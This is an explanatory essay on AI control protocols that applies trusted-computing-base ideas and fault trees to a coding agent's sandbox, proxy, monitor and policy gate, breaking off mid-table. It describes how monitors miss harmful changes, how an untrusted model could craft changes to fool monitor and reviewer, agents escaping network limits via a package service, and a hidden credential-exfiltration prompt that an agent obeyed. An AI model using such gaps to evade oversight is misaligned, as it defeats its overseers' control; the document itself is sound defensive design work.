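# What Must Be Trusted in an AI Control Protocol, and How Small It Can Be

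## How a control protocol works and what security engineers mean by trust

An AI control protocol is a set of rules and machinery that limits and checks what an AI model does, so that people can get useful work from the model without assuming that it means well. The model is usually an agent, which works through a task by calling tools in a loop to open files, run commands and send requests over a network. Engineers call it the untrusted model. It may be harmless, but the people responsible for the protocol don't assume so in their safety argument and rely on other parts of the protocol instead.

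An agent can do damage because a web page gave it hostile instructions, because it made a mistake, or because training left it with aims that its developers never wanted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer-security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats these causes alike. The goal is to stop a prohibited action before it happens, and the argument for security should still hold if the model is replaced. An operating system already treats the programs it runs this way. It has to cope with any request a hostile program might make, without first finding out which programs are hostile.

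*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) sorts defences for agents into three levels. At the model level, developers train the model to resist manipulation. At the system level, they isolate it and check its actions. At the user level, they add approvals, permissions and audits. A control protocol belongs to the system and user levels. Good training leaves less for the other defences to do, but the safety argument must not depend on it.

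### One change, from bug report to main branch

Imagine a software firm whose billing program crashes on invoices dated 29 February. An engineer hands the bug to a coding agent.

The scaffold, which is the program around the model, acts first. It builds a prompt from the bug report and a description of the available tools, sends the prompt to the model and reads the reply. The model only produces text. When the text contains a request to open a file or run a command, the scaffold turns the request into a tool call and carries it out if the firm's rules permit. The early requests are routine. The agent lists the repository, opens the module that handles dates and searches for the code that uses it.

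The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds a working copy of the repository but none of the firm's customer data or passwords. There the agent reproduces the crash, traces it to an outdated date library and asks to install a newer version. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet, so the request goes through an egress proxy, a service that blocks requests to any destination not on its list of allowed ones. The public package registry is on the list, so the proxy fetches the library and passes it back.

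The agent then edits two files, runs the tests again and proposes merging forty lines of code into the main branch, the version from which the firm builds the software it ships. A second language model, the monitor, reads the new code and the record of the commands that led up to it, then returns a score for how suspicious they seem together. A leap-year fix that also changed the login page should score high.

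The last component is the policy gate, which is ordinary deterministic code that allows or refuses each action by fixed rules. Every earlier tool call also passed through the gate before the scaffold carried it out, but most of those calls matched a simple rule, such as one that permits any reading inside the working copy. Merging has stricter rules. The firm's gate admits a change on its own only if the tests passed, the monitor's score is below a threshold and the change leaves the build and deployment settings alone. A change with a high score, or one that touches those settings, waits until an engineer reviews and approves it. The gate also sends one in fifty of the remaining changes to an engineer at random. If the monitor crashes and returns no score, the gate refuses the merge. Engineers call this failing closed, which means that an action does not go ahead when a part breaks or cannot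 decide. The scaffold, the proxy and the gate each write what they did to a log.

The leap-year fix scores low and escapes the random draw, so it reaches the main branch without any person having looked at it.

### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers call a part trusted, with respect to a stated safety property, if it can break that property by failing. The word describes a kind of dependence, whereas in ordinary speech it is a compliment. Suppose the firm's stated property is that nothing in the sandbox can send source code to an address outside the approved list. The egress proxy is then trusted, because one bug in how it compares addresses would be enough to let the code out.

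Engineers call a part trustworthy when there is good evidence that it will not fail. The proxy is trusted whether or not it is trustworthy, so an untested proxy written in an afternoon is exactly as trusted as one with a mathematical proof of correctness. Engineers can improve a design by collecting better evidence about the trusted parts or by rearranging the system so that fewer parts are trusted. All the parts trusted for a given property make up its trusted base, which can differ from one property to another.

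### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The idea of collecting the trusted parts in one small place developed in American military computing. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. No commercial operating system could keep a determined user away from other people's data, so the Air Force either paid for separate machines or cleared everybody to the level of the most secret file. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the findings of a panel that the Air Force had asked how to solve this problem.

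The panel worried less about outsiders than about people with legitimate accounts who could write and run their own programs, a threat it called the malicious user. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson explained that the term avoided futile arguments about an individual's motives, since a foreign agent and a disgruntled employee call for the same defence. People who design control protocols treat a model's intentions in much the same way.

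Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, the notion that something checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what that program may do. The list amounts to a table. Its rows are subjects, the users and programs that act, and its columns are objects, the things they act upon. Each cell holds the permitted kinds of access. A few rows for the imaginary firm might look like this:

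| | Working copy in the sandbox | Package registry | Main branch | Rules of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | read, write, execute | read | read, propose | none |
| Monitor | read | none | read | none |
| Reviewing engineer | read | read | read, approve | read |
| Security engineer | read | read | read | read, write |

Anderson used a separate name, "reference validation mechanism", for the hardware and software that implemented the concept, but later writers often call the mechanism itself the reference monitor. In the firm, the policy gate does most of this job and the proxy does the network part. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts such a split if the checkpoints together cover every action that matters and nothing can bypass them.

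Anderson made three demands of the mechanism and gave a reason for each:

1. It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its checks are worth nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. If the checks stop for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to examine.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system. Anderson's second volume equates this with being capable of proof.

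GCOS III, an operating system of the day that ran on a Honeywell computer, did not meet the demands. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call on the operating system for jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would not meet the demands either, because the mechanism would then contain between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

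The panel also demanded analysis because it thought that testing by attack could reveal flaws but not rule them out. If a team of hired attackers fails to break in, the system's security is still unknown, because the team may have missed flaws.

The name "trusted computing base" was in use by the end of the 1970s. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, written at the MITRE Corporation for a Defense Department programme, defined it as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system". Nibaldi restated the three demands as completeness, self-protection and verifiability. The specification therefore advised keeping any operation not strictly about security out of the base, so that examiners can concentrate on the ones that are. If the base provably enforces the policy, the rest of the system cannot violate that policy, however badly written the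 rest is. A companion report, *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems* (1979), suggested how to evaluate the internal protection of whole systems.

This work led to the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), which security engineers call the Orange Book. It sorts computer systems into four divisions, from D (lowest) to A (highest), and centers its grading on the trusted computing base. It defines that term more broadly than Nibaldi does, as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy.

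The Orange Book deliberately applies the term "trusted computing base" even to systems whose checking mechanism is too large or complex to meet Anderson's third demand, so a trusted computing base can be as big as an entire operating system. The term covers whatever a system's security depends on, whether or not anyone could examine it all. The Orange Book does warn that confidence in the base becomes harder to reach as the amount of code grows. It also notes that a base enforces its policy correctly only if administrators enter the right settings, such as each user's clearance. At the firm, the administrators are whoever writes the proxy's list of destinations and the gate's rules.

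### Five principles of design

Saltzer and Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial that computer scientists still teach from, in 1975, between Anderson's study and the Orange Book. They observed that nobody had a complete method for building large systems without security flaws, and offered eight design principles drawn from experience. Five of them are directly relevant to control protocols.

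Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. This is good advice for any program, but Saltzer and Schroeder had a specific reason to recommend it for protection mechanisms. Normal use exposes ordinary bugs but not unwanted ways in, because ordinary users do not look for them. Someone therefore has to inspect the mechanism line by line, which is practical only when it is small.

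Under least privilege, every program and user has only the permissions the job requires. This reduces the harm an accident can do and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. One way to apply the principle is to use capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object together with the right to use it. (The term does not refer here to an AI model's abilities.) The firm could give the agent's session a capability to read this one repository, and the session would have no way even to request another.

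Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. Complete mediation requires the guard to check every access to every object. This is Anderson's "always invoked" requirement, stated as a rule for designers. It applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. It also requires designers to be skeptical of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. For example, if an agent edits a change after an engineer approves it, a gate that relies only on the stored approval will merge code that nobody approved.

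The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless it is explicitly permitted. Mistakes are then safer and easier to notice. If the proxy has a list of permitted addresses and somebody forgets one, a download fails and an engineer soon reports it. If the proxy has a list of forbidden addresses instead, a forgotten address stays reachable, and perhaps nobody ever notices. Failing closed applies the same principle to breakdowns, so a component that stops working should block access rather than allow it.

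Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to open a lock instead of one, as with a bank's safe-deposit boxes. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. The firm follows this principle when it requires both the gate's checks and an engineer's approval for a change to the deployment settings.

Saltzer and Schroeder thought these principles served best as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one deserves a careful second look, but the designers may then decide that the breach is harmless.

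Engineers usually gather evidence about a trusted part by inspecting and testing it. The most demanding method is formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, which states precisely what the program must do. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Larger programs are harder to verify because the proof must cover everything the code could do on any input, and each added feature brings more behaviour to cover, including its interactions with existing features.

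## When a component counts as trusted

Good evidence about a part is expensive, and a proof is usually the most expensive kind, so engineers want to know exactly which parts need it. Calling a part trusted if it can break a property by failing leaves open what the rest of the system is doing at the time. A more exact test is this:

A component is trusted for a property P if some behaviour of that component can violate P even when every other component works as specified.

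In *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, Lampson (1990) describes the trusted components as those that must work correctly for the whole system to be secure.

"Some behaviour" covers anything the part could do through its connections, including damaging other parts and doing things its designers never intended. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKernel* that the agents and the policy engine in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit share a single process. If a firm ran its scaffold and its policy gate that way, a bug in the scaffold could overwrite the gate's rules. The gate would then admit the bad action because of a fault in the scaffold, so the scaffold is trusted too. In Lampson's version of this point, if a component belongs to the trusted base, so does everything it depends on.

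Unlike the other parts, the untrusted model has an empty specification, because the safety argument relies on no assumptions about it. Anything the model does therefore counts as working as specified, and anyone testing the egress proxy has to consider the worst requests the model could send. A proxy that mishandles one address in a billion fails the test, because the model might request that address.

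### Five properties and their trusted bases

Lampson insisted that a trusted system must be trusted for something, and gave the example of an elevator. A simple brake stops the car if it ever exceeds a fixed speed. The scheduling system may be far more complicated, but nobody has to trust it for safety, because the brake doesn't depend on it. (People waiting on the fourth floor do depend on it, for a different property.)

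The software firm with the leap-year bug might want five properties from its control protocol:

1. No outside effect without approval. The gate is trusted, since it could let a merge through without applying its rules. The sandbox is trusted because an agent that escaped could go around the gate. The monitor and the reviewing engineer are not trusted for this property. A wrong score or a careless signature produces a bad approval, which is still an approval.

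2. No data leaves except by approved channels. This property depends on the sandbox and the proxy, and also on anyone who can read the data and has another way to send it out. As Lampson noted, people with permission to read a secret are trusted not to publish it in the newspaper. The gate is not trusted here if it has no outside connection of its own, because a bad merge only moves code around inside the firm.

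3. Every action is recorded. The scaffold, the proxy and the gate all write to the log, and any of them could leave something out. The monitor and the reviewer could judge every change wrongly without damaging the record. *Right to History* (2026) describes PunkGo, a system designed around a property of this kind. Its trusted kernel contains the event log and the modules that check and prove entries, while the agents, their tools and the network all stay outside.

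4. Harmful changes are caught before they are merged. The gate, the monitor and the reviewer all matter, in combinations that depend on how the firm connects them. The log matters as well, because the monitor reads the record of earlier commands and a false record could mislead it. So does the proxy, if it could deliver a tampered library in place of the real one.

5. The agent can be stopped. If the stop button only sends the model a message asking it to finish, the property depends on the model. If the button shuts down the sandbox, it depends on the button, the software that controls the sandbox, and the sandbox itself, which must keep the agent from continuing elsewhere. Lampson's example of a part trusted for availability was the power supply. Here a power cut does no harm, since it stops the agent.

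The test can also expose parts that nobody had thought of as security components. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident at OpenAI in which agents got past network restrictions through a shared service that supplied software packages. Network isolation depended on that service, so it counts as trusted.

### Parts trusted only in combination

Testing components one at a time misses those that back each other up. Suppose the monitor and the reviewer both examine every change, and either can block it. Neither can let a harmful change through alone, so neither counts as trusted under the membership test, but the change gets in if both miss the problem. This arrangement is the two-key lock from Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. Lampson described the human version as trusting two people only when they act together.

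Fault-tree analysis, which engineers developed in the early 1960s, handles such combinations. The analyst starts from one unwanted outcome and works down to the individual failures that could cause it, joining them with AND and OR. Each outcome gets its own tree, just as each property has its own trusted base. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports that analysts of the Minuteman missile drew only three trees, one for each kind of accidental launch or ignition they wanted to rule out.

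A cut set is a combination of failures that can cause the unwanted outcome. It is minimal if removing any one failure means the rest can no longer cause that outcome. The membership test finds the minimal cut sets with one member, which the NASA handbook calls single failures. A part is jointly trusted for a property if its failure is in a minimal cut set with two or more members. A part whose failure is in no minimal cut set is not trusted for that property.

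The following example uses invented numbers for the firm's protocol and leaves out the log and the proxy. The agent has proposed a harmful change. The gate fails with probability 0.001, and when it fails, it merges the change whatever the monitor and the reviewer decided. The monitor misses the harm with probability 0.2, and the reviewer misses it with probability 0.3. The three failures are independent, the reviewer sees every change, and an objection from either the monitor or the reviewer is enough to block the change if the gate works.

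The minimal cut sets are {gate} and {monitor, reviewer}. The second has probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The harmful change stays out only if neither cut set occurs, so the probability that it gets in is

1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.06) ≈ 0.061.

Analysts often just add the probabilities of the cut sets, which also gives 0.061 here. The shortcut works well when the probabilities are small.

The firm could connect the same three parts differently without changing how reliable any of them is:

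| Arrangement | Minimal cut sets | Chance that the harmful change gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees every change; either objection blocks it | {gate}, {monitor, reviewer} | 0.061 |
| Reviewer sees every change and can overrule the monitor | {gate}, {reviewer} | 0.301 |
| Reviewer sees only what the monitor flags, and has the last word | {gate}, {monitor}, {reviewer} | 0.441 |

Which components count as trusted depends on how they are connected. In the last arrangement, the monitor alone is a cut set because a harmful change it misses never reaches the reviewer. The reviewer alone is also a cut set because a flagged change still gets in if the reviewer wrongly clears it. Even a reviewer who never wrongly cleared a flagged change would lower the figure only to 0.201.

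The last arrangement is also close to the firm's actual rule, apart from the random check on one in fifty unflagged changes. That check only lowers the chance from 0.441 to about 0.438. It mainly helps the firm estimate how often the monitor misses something.

Fault trees can also show how much evidence would be enough. *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (2024) defines a minimal path set as a minimal set of parts that guarantees the system keeps working as long as those parts work. The first arrangement has two such sets, {gate, monitor} and {gate, reviewer}. If the firm could prove that the gate and the monitor never fail, it would need no evidence about the reviewer. In the last arrangement, the only minimal path set contains all three parts, so the firm would need evidence about each of them.

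The probabilities deserve less confidence than the cut sets because they treat gate failures as accidents. By this calculation, a perfect gate would improve the first arrangement only from 0.061 to 0.060, which understates the gate's importance if an agent can find a kind of request that the gate mishandles. The agent could send that kind of request every time, and the gate's failure probability would then be close to 1. Christodorescu and colleagues make the same point about a checker that correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time, since an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%.

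The calculation also assumes that the monitor and the reviewer fail independently. If the reviewer instead misses everything the monitor misses, with the same individual miss rates, the first arrangement lets the harmful change in with probability 0.201 rather than 0.061. *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (2023) explains the standard remedy, which is to add the common cause to the tree as a separate failure. Suppose neither the monitor nor the reviewer can recognise one harmful change in twenty, and the earlier miss rates hold for the rest. This shared blind spot is then a cut set with a single member, and the probability of letting the harmful change in rises from 0.061 to about 0.108.

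Independence is harder to justify when attacks are deliberate. *Schneider on Security* observes that accidental failures in physically separate copies of a component tend to be independent, but an attack that works on one copy would probably work on the others. In *Design Principles for Security*, Benzel, Irvine and colleagues warn that a second layer of protection may be illusory if it resembles the first, and recommend mechanisms that differ significantly. The firm would have to measure how far a particular monitor and reviewer share blind spots.

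### Failing closed, keeping secrets and finding out afterwards

A gate that fails closed when the monitor crashes keeps those crashes from being dangerous, but the monitor must still be trusted because it can return a low score for a harmful change. The gate cannot distinguish that score from a correct one. Benzel and colleagues note that the components that use a part may be unable to detect its failure.

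The safe direction also depends on the property. A stop button that has to send a signal to the sandbox stops working if the connection breaks. The firm could instead let the agent's permission to run expire every ten minutes unless a control service renews it. A broken connection would then stop the agent within ten minutes. The firm would still have to trust whatever enforces the expiry and the control service, which could keep renewing the permission after somebody pressed the button.

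A component may be trusted to keep data secret without being trusted to preserve its integrity, meaning to protect it from improper changes. A code-search service that the firm runs on a read-only copy of its repository could leak every line but could not alter the main branch. An outside company that stores encrypted backups without the key cannot read the files but can damage them. *Untrusted Hosts and Confidentiality*, by Zdancewic, Zheng and colleagues, describes a programming method based on this distinction. The programmer labels data with confidentiality and integrity policies, and a tool automatically divides the program among computers trusted to different degrees.

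*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, limits trust in a similar way. Outside providers are trusted only as far as their declared role requires, and the human operator is trusted when accepting an approval or a release of data.

An auditor who reads yesterday's merges is not trusted for the property that harmful changes are caught before they are merged, because those merges have already happened. If the firm also promises to find and reverse any harmful merge within a day, the auditor is trusted for that promise. So is the log, if the auditor works from it, which is why Benzel and colleagues want the audit trail protected from unauthorized changes.

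Lampson called accountability "a vital last resort", on the grounds that every computer system can be compromised from within. Accountability is weaker protection than prevention because some effects are permanent. Although the firm can reverse a merge, for example, it cannot recall source code once a stranger has it.

### Whether the model belongs in the trusted base

Researchers disagree about whether to count the AI model itself as trusted. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, define the trusted base as the components "whose compromise undermines system security". Their list starts with the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). But they also call the model an untrusted code generator whose output needs checking before it runs.

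*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* excludes the model from the trusted base. The base consists of the host operating system, the sandboxing and isolation mechanisms, the policy, the reference monitor and any machinery the system has for tracking sensitive data. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) also treats the model as untrusted. In its proposed system, Trinity, deterministic checks control every privileged action even if an attacker has completely taken over the model.

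The membership test explains most of the disagreement. For the property that no data leaves except by approved channels, the model is outside the base, because the property holds however badly the model behaves, provided the sandbox, the proxy and the other parts work as specified. The model is also outside the base for approval and recording, and for stopping if the stop button shuts down the sandbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* addresses properties of this type. It covers how the model interacts with files, commands and networks, and sets aside deception and hallucination inside the model.

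Dehghantanha and Homayoun also list the integrity of the agent's behaviour as an asset to protect, meaning that the agent follows its intended policies and goals. Suppose the firm wants the agent to give engineers an honest account of what it changed. The sandbox, proxy and gate can all work perfectly while the model writes a false summary. Because the model's specification is empty, the property fails even though every part meets its specification. The firm can defend the property only by finding another part that reliably catches false summaries or by assuming that the model writes true ones. If it assumes this, the model is trusted, and the weights and system prompt also belong in the base because changing either could change how the model behaves.

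Christodorescu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the model becomes a central part of the trusted base in many AI systems. A company that relies on having trained its model never to do something has put the model in the base, whether or not it meant to. They compared trusting the model to relying on hardware memory protection that works only with some probability, and thought it might be impossible to build provable defences on such a foundation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a later paper by several of the same people, recommends moving enforcement out of the model. The two positions are compatible, since the first describes how these systems are commonly built and the second proposes a better design.

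*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) assumes that the cloud provider may be hostile. Its design treats models and prompts as untrusted until the system has measured them and included them in the agent's attested identity, a verifiable record of what is running. This can reveal that somebody has swapped the model, but it does not show that the original model will behave honestly.

The property about harmful changes is the hardest case. If the monitor were specified to flag every harmful change, and a flag always blocked the merge, the model would be outside the trusted base. But the monitor in the example misses one harmful change in five, so it could be specified to catch at most 80% of them. The reviewer could be specified to catch 70%. The model might then write a harmful change that both miss, even though both meet their specifications.

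The firm could respond by weakening the property to require only that at most 7% of harmful changes get through. The model stays outside the base for this weaker property only if the monitor and the reviewer, separately and together, perform as well on changes the model has designed to fool them. Otherwise the firm is relying on the model not to try to fool them.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) places classifiers, programs that sort actions or data by kind, outside its trusted base because their answers may be wrong. Deterministic code enforces whatever result they return. Excluding classifiers is correct if the protocol only has to guarantee that every action receives a verdict before it runs, because a wrong verdict doesn't break that guarantee. But if it has to guarantee that no harmful action runs, a classifier counts as trusted when its mistaken "safe" verdict is enough to release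 an action.

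## The components of an agent deployment and which ones are trusted

The membership test applies to one part in one arrangement at a time, so taking an inventory means testing each part of the firm's protocol. The inventory also includes the store that holds passwords and keys and the tools that administrators use to install and configure everything else, although neither played a role in the leap-year fix.

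The firm wants five properties: approval (the agent has no outside effect without it), secrecy (data leaves only by approved channels), recording (every action reaches the log), screening (the firm catches harmful changes before merging them) and stopping.

### Scaffold, monitor and gate

The scaffold contains an output parser, the code that turns the model's text into a structured request. If the model is hostile, the parser works on hostile input. If a request is ambiguous, the gate can approve one interpretation while the scaffold carries out another. The firm then gets an outside effect that nobody approved, even though the gate applied its rules correctly to its own interpretation.

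The scaffold also runs outside the sandbox, on an ordinary server with a network connection to the company that hosts the model. A faulty scaffold could leak source code over that connection, leave an action out of the log, or give the monitor a false record of the agent's commands. It must therefore be trusted for approval, secrecy, recording and screening. It does not need to be trusted for stopping, provided it cannot start a new sandbox after someone presses the stop button.

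Most of the scaffold can move out of the trusted base. The gate would have to execute and record exactly the request it checked, instead of handing it back. The scaffold would hold no keys and would run inside the sandbox, where all traffic, including its calls to the model, goes through the proxy. A bug in the scaffold would then give the agent no new power. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a team of agents built this way. The loop that drives each agent is untrusted, and the seL4 kernel refuses any tool call the agent has no capability for.

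Developers may move the scaffold in the opposite direction for practical reasons. Anthropic's Claude Cowork is an agent that works on files on the user's own computer. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, any failure during the virtual machine's startup made the product unusable, so the engineers moved the agent's loop to the host computer and left only code execution inside. Anthropic judged the security cost to be minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks that code can reach. This is right about the code inside, but a bug in the loop can now affect the user's real machine, so the loop is now part of the trusted base.

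In many products, the scaffold also does the gate's job. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three coding agents that run on developers' machines: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They found the access checks inside individual tools. A rule in the file-editing tool does not apply to the command shell, which can access the same files, so every tool that can access a file is trusted to protect it.

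The monitor has a much smaller role, since a wrong score damages only screening. If an outside company runs the monitor on its own servers, secrecy can also fail, because the monitor reads the firm's source code. If the monitor has its own tools, the test must be repeated to cover everything it could do with them, because the monitor reads text that the agent wrote and might obey it.

The classifier that approves commands in Claude Code's "auto mode" is a monitor of this kind. Anthropic reports that it misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Anthropic describes the classifier as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox.

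A firm can remove a language-model judge from the trusted base for screening, but it may lose a lot of useful work. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which fixed rules decide most actions and a language model decides only those the rules leave open. The model cannot overturn a refusal, and the system blocks the action if the model gives no readable answer, but a wrong "release" can still let a bad action through. Hempel and colleagues therefore also tested a strict version that refuses everything the rules leave open. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, attacks succeeded about as rarely as they did with the model in place, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 85.1% to 42.7%.

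The policy gate is trusted to approve and screen, and also to record, because it writes its own log entries. It cannot be moved outside the trusted set, because any component that took over its decisions would become the gate. Engineers can only shrink it or collect better evidence about it.

The gate's rules need evidence that they are correct, as its code does. Alhindi's list of what must be trusted includes the assumption that the policy file "says what its author intends". A gate with flawless code but a badly written rule will consistently merge the wrong changes. Rules also can't settle every question about an action. In Alhindi's example, a team of agents pays a company's suppliers, and one agent has the right to approve payments. If that agent approves a false invoice, no capability check will detect it.

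### Sandbox, proxy and keys

The sandbox is trusted for all five properties because an agent that escaped it could get around the gate, the proxy, the log and the stop switch. The software that creates and destroys sandboxes belongs in the base for the same reason. The firm needs a sandbox as long as the agent runs code of its own, but it can choose how much software the isolation depends on.

Cowork's virtual machine, for example, has six main isolation mechanisms. Two of them work from outside the guest operating system (the one inside the virtual machine) and would hold even if the agent gained full control of it. The other four depend on the guest's kernel. If a property needs only the two outer mechanisms, its trusted base doesn't include any of the guest operating system.

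Small pieces of code around the sandbox can matter as much as the isolation itself. For example, Cowork lets the user share folders with the agent, and a shared folder may contain a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. That location can be outside the shared folder, so the software has to follow the link before it checks whether access is permitted. The few lines of code that enforce this order are trusted for secrecy.

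The egress proxy is trusted for secrecy, but the other four properties also depend on it. Approval depends on it because an upload that changes something on an outside server is an outside effect. The proxy also logs network requests, which recording relies on, and it could deliver a tampered library, which would undermine screening. If it let the agent start a job on an outside machine, stopping the sandbox would not stop that job.

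Some of these dependencies are easy to remove. If the gate compares each library with a cryptographic fingerprint that an engineer recorded earlier, it can detect a tampered copy from the proxy. The firm could also remove the network connection and install the libraries in advance, but it would then have to trust whoever prepares them.

Other shared services can also be trusted components. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the package service was the only permitted route to the outside in the incident mentioned earlier, which led to an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Engineers often install such services to make downloads faster and more reliable, and may never review them as security boundaries. The test applies to any service that both the agent and the outside world can reach, including one that only looks up network addresses.

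The model provider is a shared service of this kind. It is trusted for secrecy because every prompt may contain the firm's source code. It is not trusted for approval, because a malicious reply from the provider is no worse than one from the model. Hempel and colleagues treat the connection to the provider as internal and assume that the provider does not collude with an attacker. They note that running the model inside the isolated environment would make this assumption unnecessary. In Alhindi's system, a relay program on the host computer passes messages between the agents and the model. The relay holds the key to the provider's service and sees every conversation.

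If the credential store gives the agent a key, the agent can use it wherever it has a route. Suppose the agent gets the key for publishing to the public package registry, which is already on the proxy's list. It could upload source code there, which breaks secrecy, or publish a package in the firm's name, which breaks approval. A key to the main branch would be useless without a route to the server that hosts the branch. So for screening, the store is trusted only jointly with whatever blocks that route.

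The firm can limit the damage by issuing credentials with fewer rights. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain and gives the virtual machine a token with reduced rights for one session. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's account. The keychain must still be trusted, but a fault inside the virtual machine exposes only the token.

### Log, stop switch, administrators and reviewers

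The log's storage is trusted for recording, since it could lose or alter entries, and for screening, since the monitor reads the log from it. If the log contains prompts and source code, anyone who receives a copy is also trusted for secrecy.

Some parts that write to the log can be left out of the trusted base. Li and colleagues observe that today's coding agents write their own audit logs, so the record depends on the program it is supposed to check. The gate and the proxy can record the same actions from outside the agent. In Alhindi's system, the kernel identifies the calling agent to the logging program, so an agent cannot make an entry under another agent's name.

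Even a complete log may not reveal harm. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reads hostile instructions in a tool's output and then sends data out. The log correctly records a successful, authorized call, so a reviewer looking only for forbidden actions would not find one.

The stop switch is trusted only to stop the agent, and to do that it has to end the running program. In the products that Li and colleagues tested, a task's identifier can refer to a wrapper around the program, so the product may report that the task has stopped while the program continues. A switch that destroys the whole sandbox avoids this problem. A firm can also install two independent switches, so that the agent keeps running only if both fail.

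Alhindi gives a supervisor program the power to stop any agent in the team. One of the agents, which is untrusted, may ask the supervisor to stop another. This does not endanger the supervisor's ability to stop agents, because the worst the untrusted agent can do is cause too many stops. Those would hinder the team's work, but whether the work gets done is a separate property.

Deployment and administration tools are trusted for all five properties, because whoever can replace the gate's code, edit the proxy's list, turn off the log or disconnect the stop switch can break any of them. The tools also create settings that nobody reads. In Alhindi's system, an administrator writes a short policy file, and a generator turns it into a full description of the system. The payments team becomes 22 separate compartments with 43 communication channels between them, and the report that lists every capability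 in the system is 60,207 lines long. An administrator can review the policy file, but mostly has to trust the generator to make the system match it.

One way to reduce this dependence is to forbid changes while the system runs. The compartments and channels in Alhindi's system stay fixed after it starts, so administrators have no tool for widening an agent's permissions during a task. The tools that must be trusted are the ones used to build the system.

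The human reviewer is trusted for screening and also for secrecy, because the reviewer reads the code and has an internet connection. Approval depends on the review screen and not on the reviewer's judgment, because a faulty screen could show one change and submit another, or register a click that nobody made. *Agent libOS* therefore adds its graphical interface to the trusted base whenever an operator turns it on, along with the Electron framework it runs on and all the outside code it uses.

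The person who gives the agent its task does not always have to be trusted. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that hid an instruction to send out credentials. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. Defences inside the model had little to detect, because they look for departures from what the user wants and this instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic hold in such a case. With those limits in place, an employee who pastes in a hostile prompt cannot break secrecy, so the employee does not have to be trusted to preserve it.

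The table applies the test to the firm's original arrangement, in which the scaffold runs outside the sandbox, the proxy checks only addresses, and the reviewer sees the changes the monitor flags. "Yes" means the part can break the property by itself, and "jointly" means it can do so only if another part also fails.

| Part | Approval | Secrecy | Recording | Screening | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
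| Scaffold and output parser | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Monitor | no | if hosted outside | no | yes | no |
| Policy gate and its rules | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Sandbox and its control software | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Egress proxy and package service | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Model provider | no | yes | no | if it hosts the monitor | no |
| Credential store | yes | yes | no | jointly | jointly |
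| Log storage | no | if copies leave the firm | yes | yes | no |
| Stop switch | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Deployment and administration tools | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Human reviewer | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Review screen | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

Moving the scaffold into the sandbox would change four of these entries from "yes" to "no". It is probably the easiest large improvement the firm could make, because it requires no new evidence about any part.

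### What published designs declare

Designers of secure agent systems usually publish a list of what they trust. Six of these lists are worth comparing, including the one in *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind. Tether runs each of an agent's commands in isolation, works out what the command did from the system calls (requests to the operating system) it observed, and checks the result against a policy. The policy checker is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs.

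| Design | How its designers present it | Declared trusted base | Members the presentation does not suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent team on seL4, by Alhindi | limits enforced by a small, formally verified kernel | seL4 kernel, generator and the description it writes, supervisor, tool programs, device drivers, relay, correct policy file | drivers, every tool, a relay on an ordinary host |
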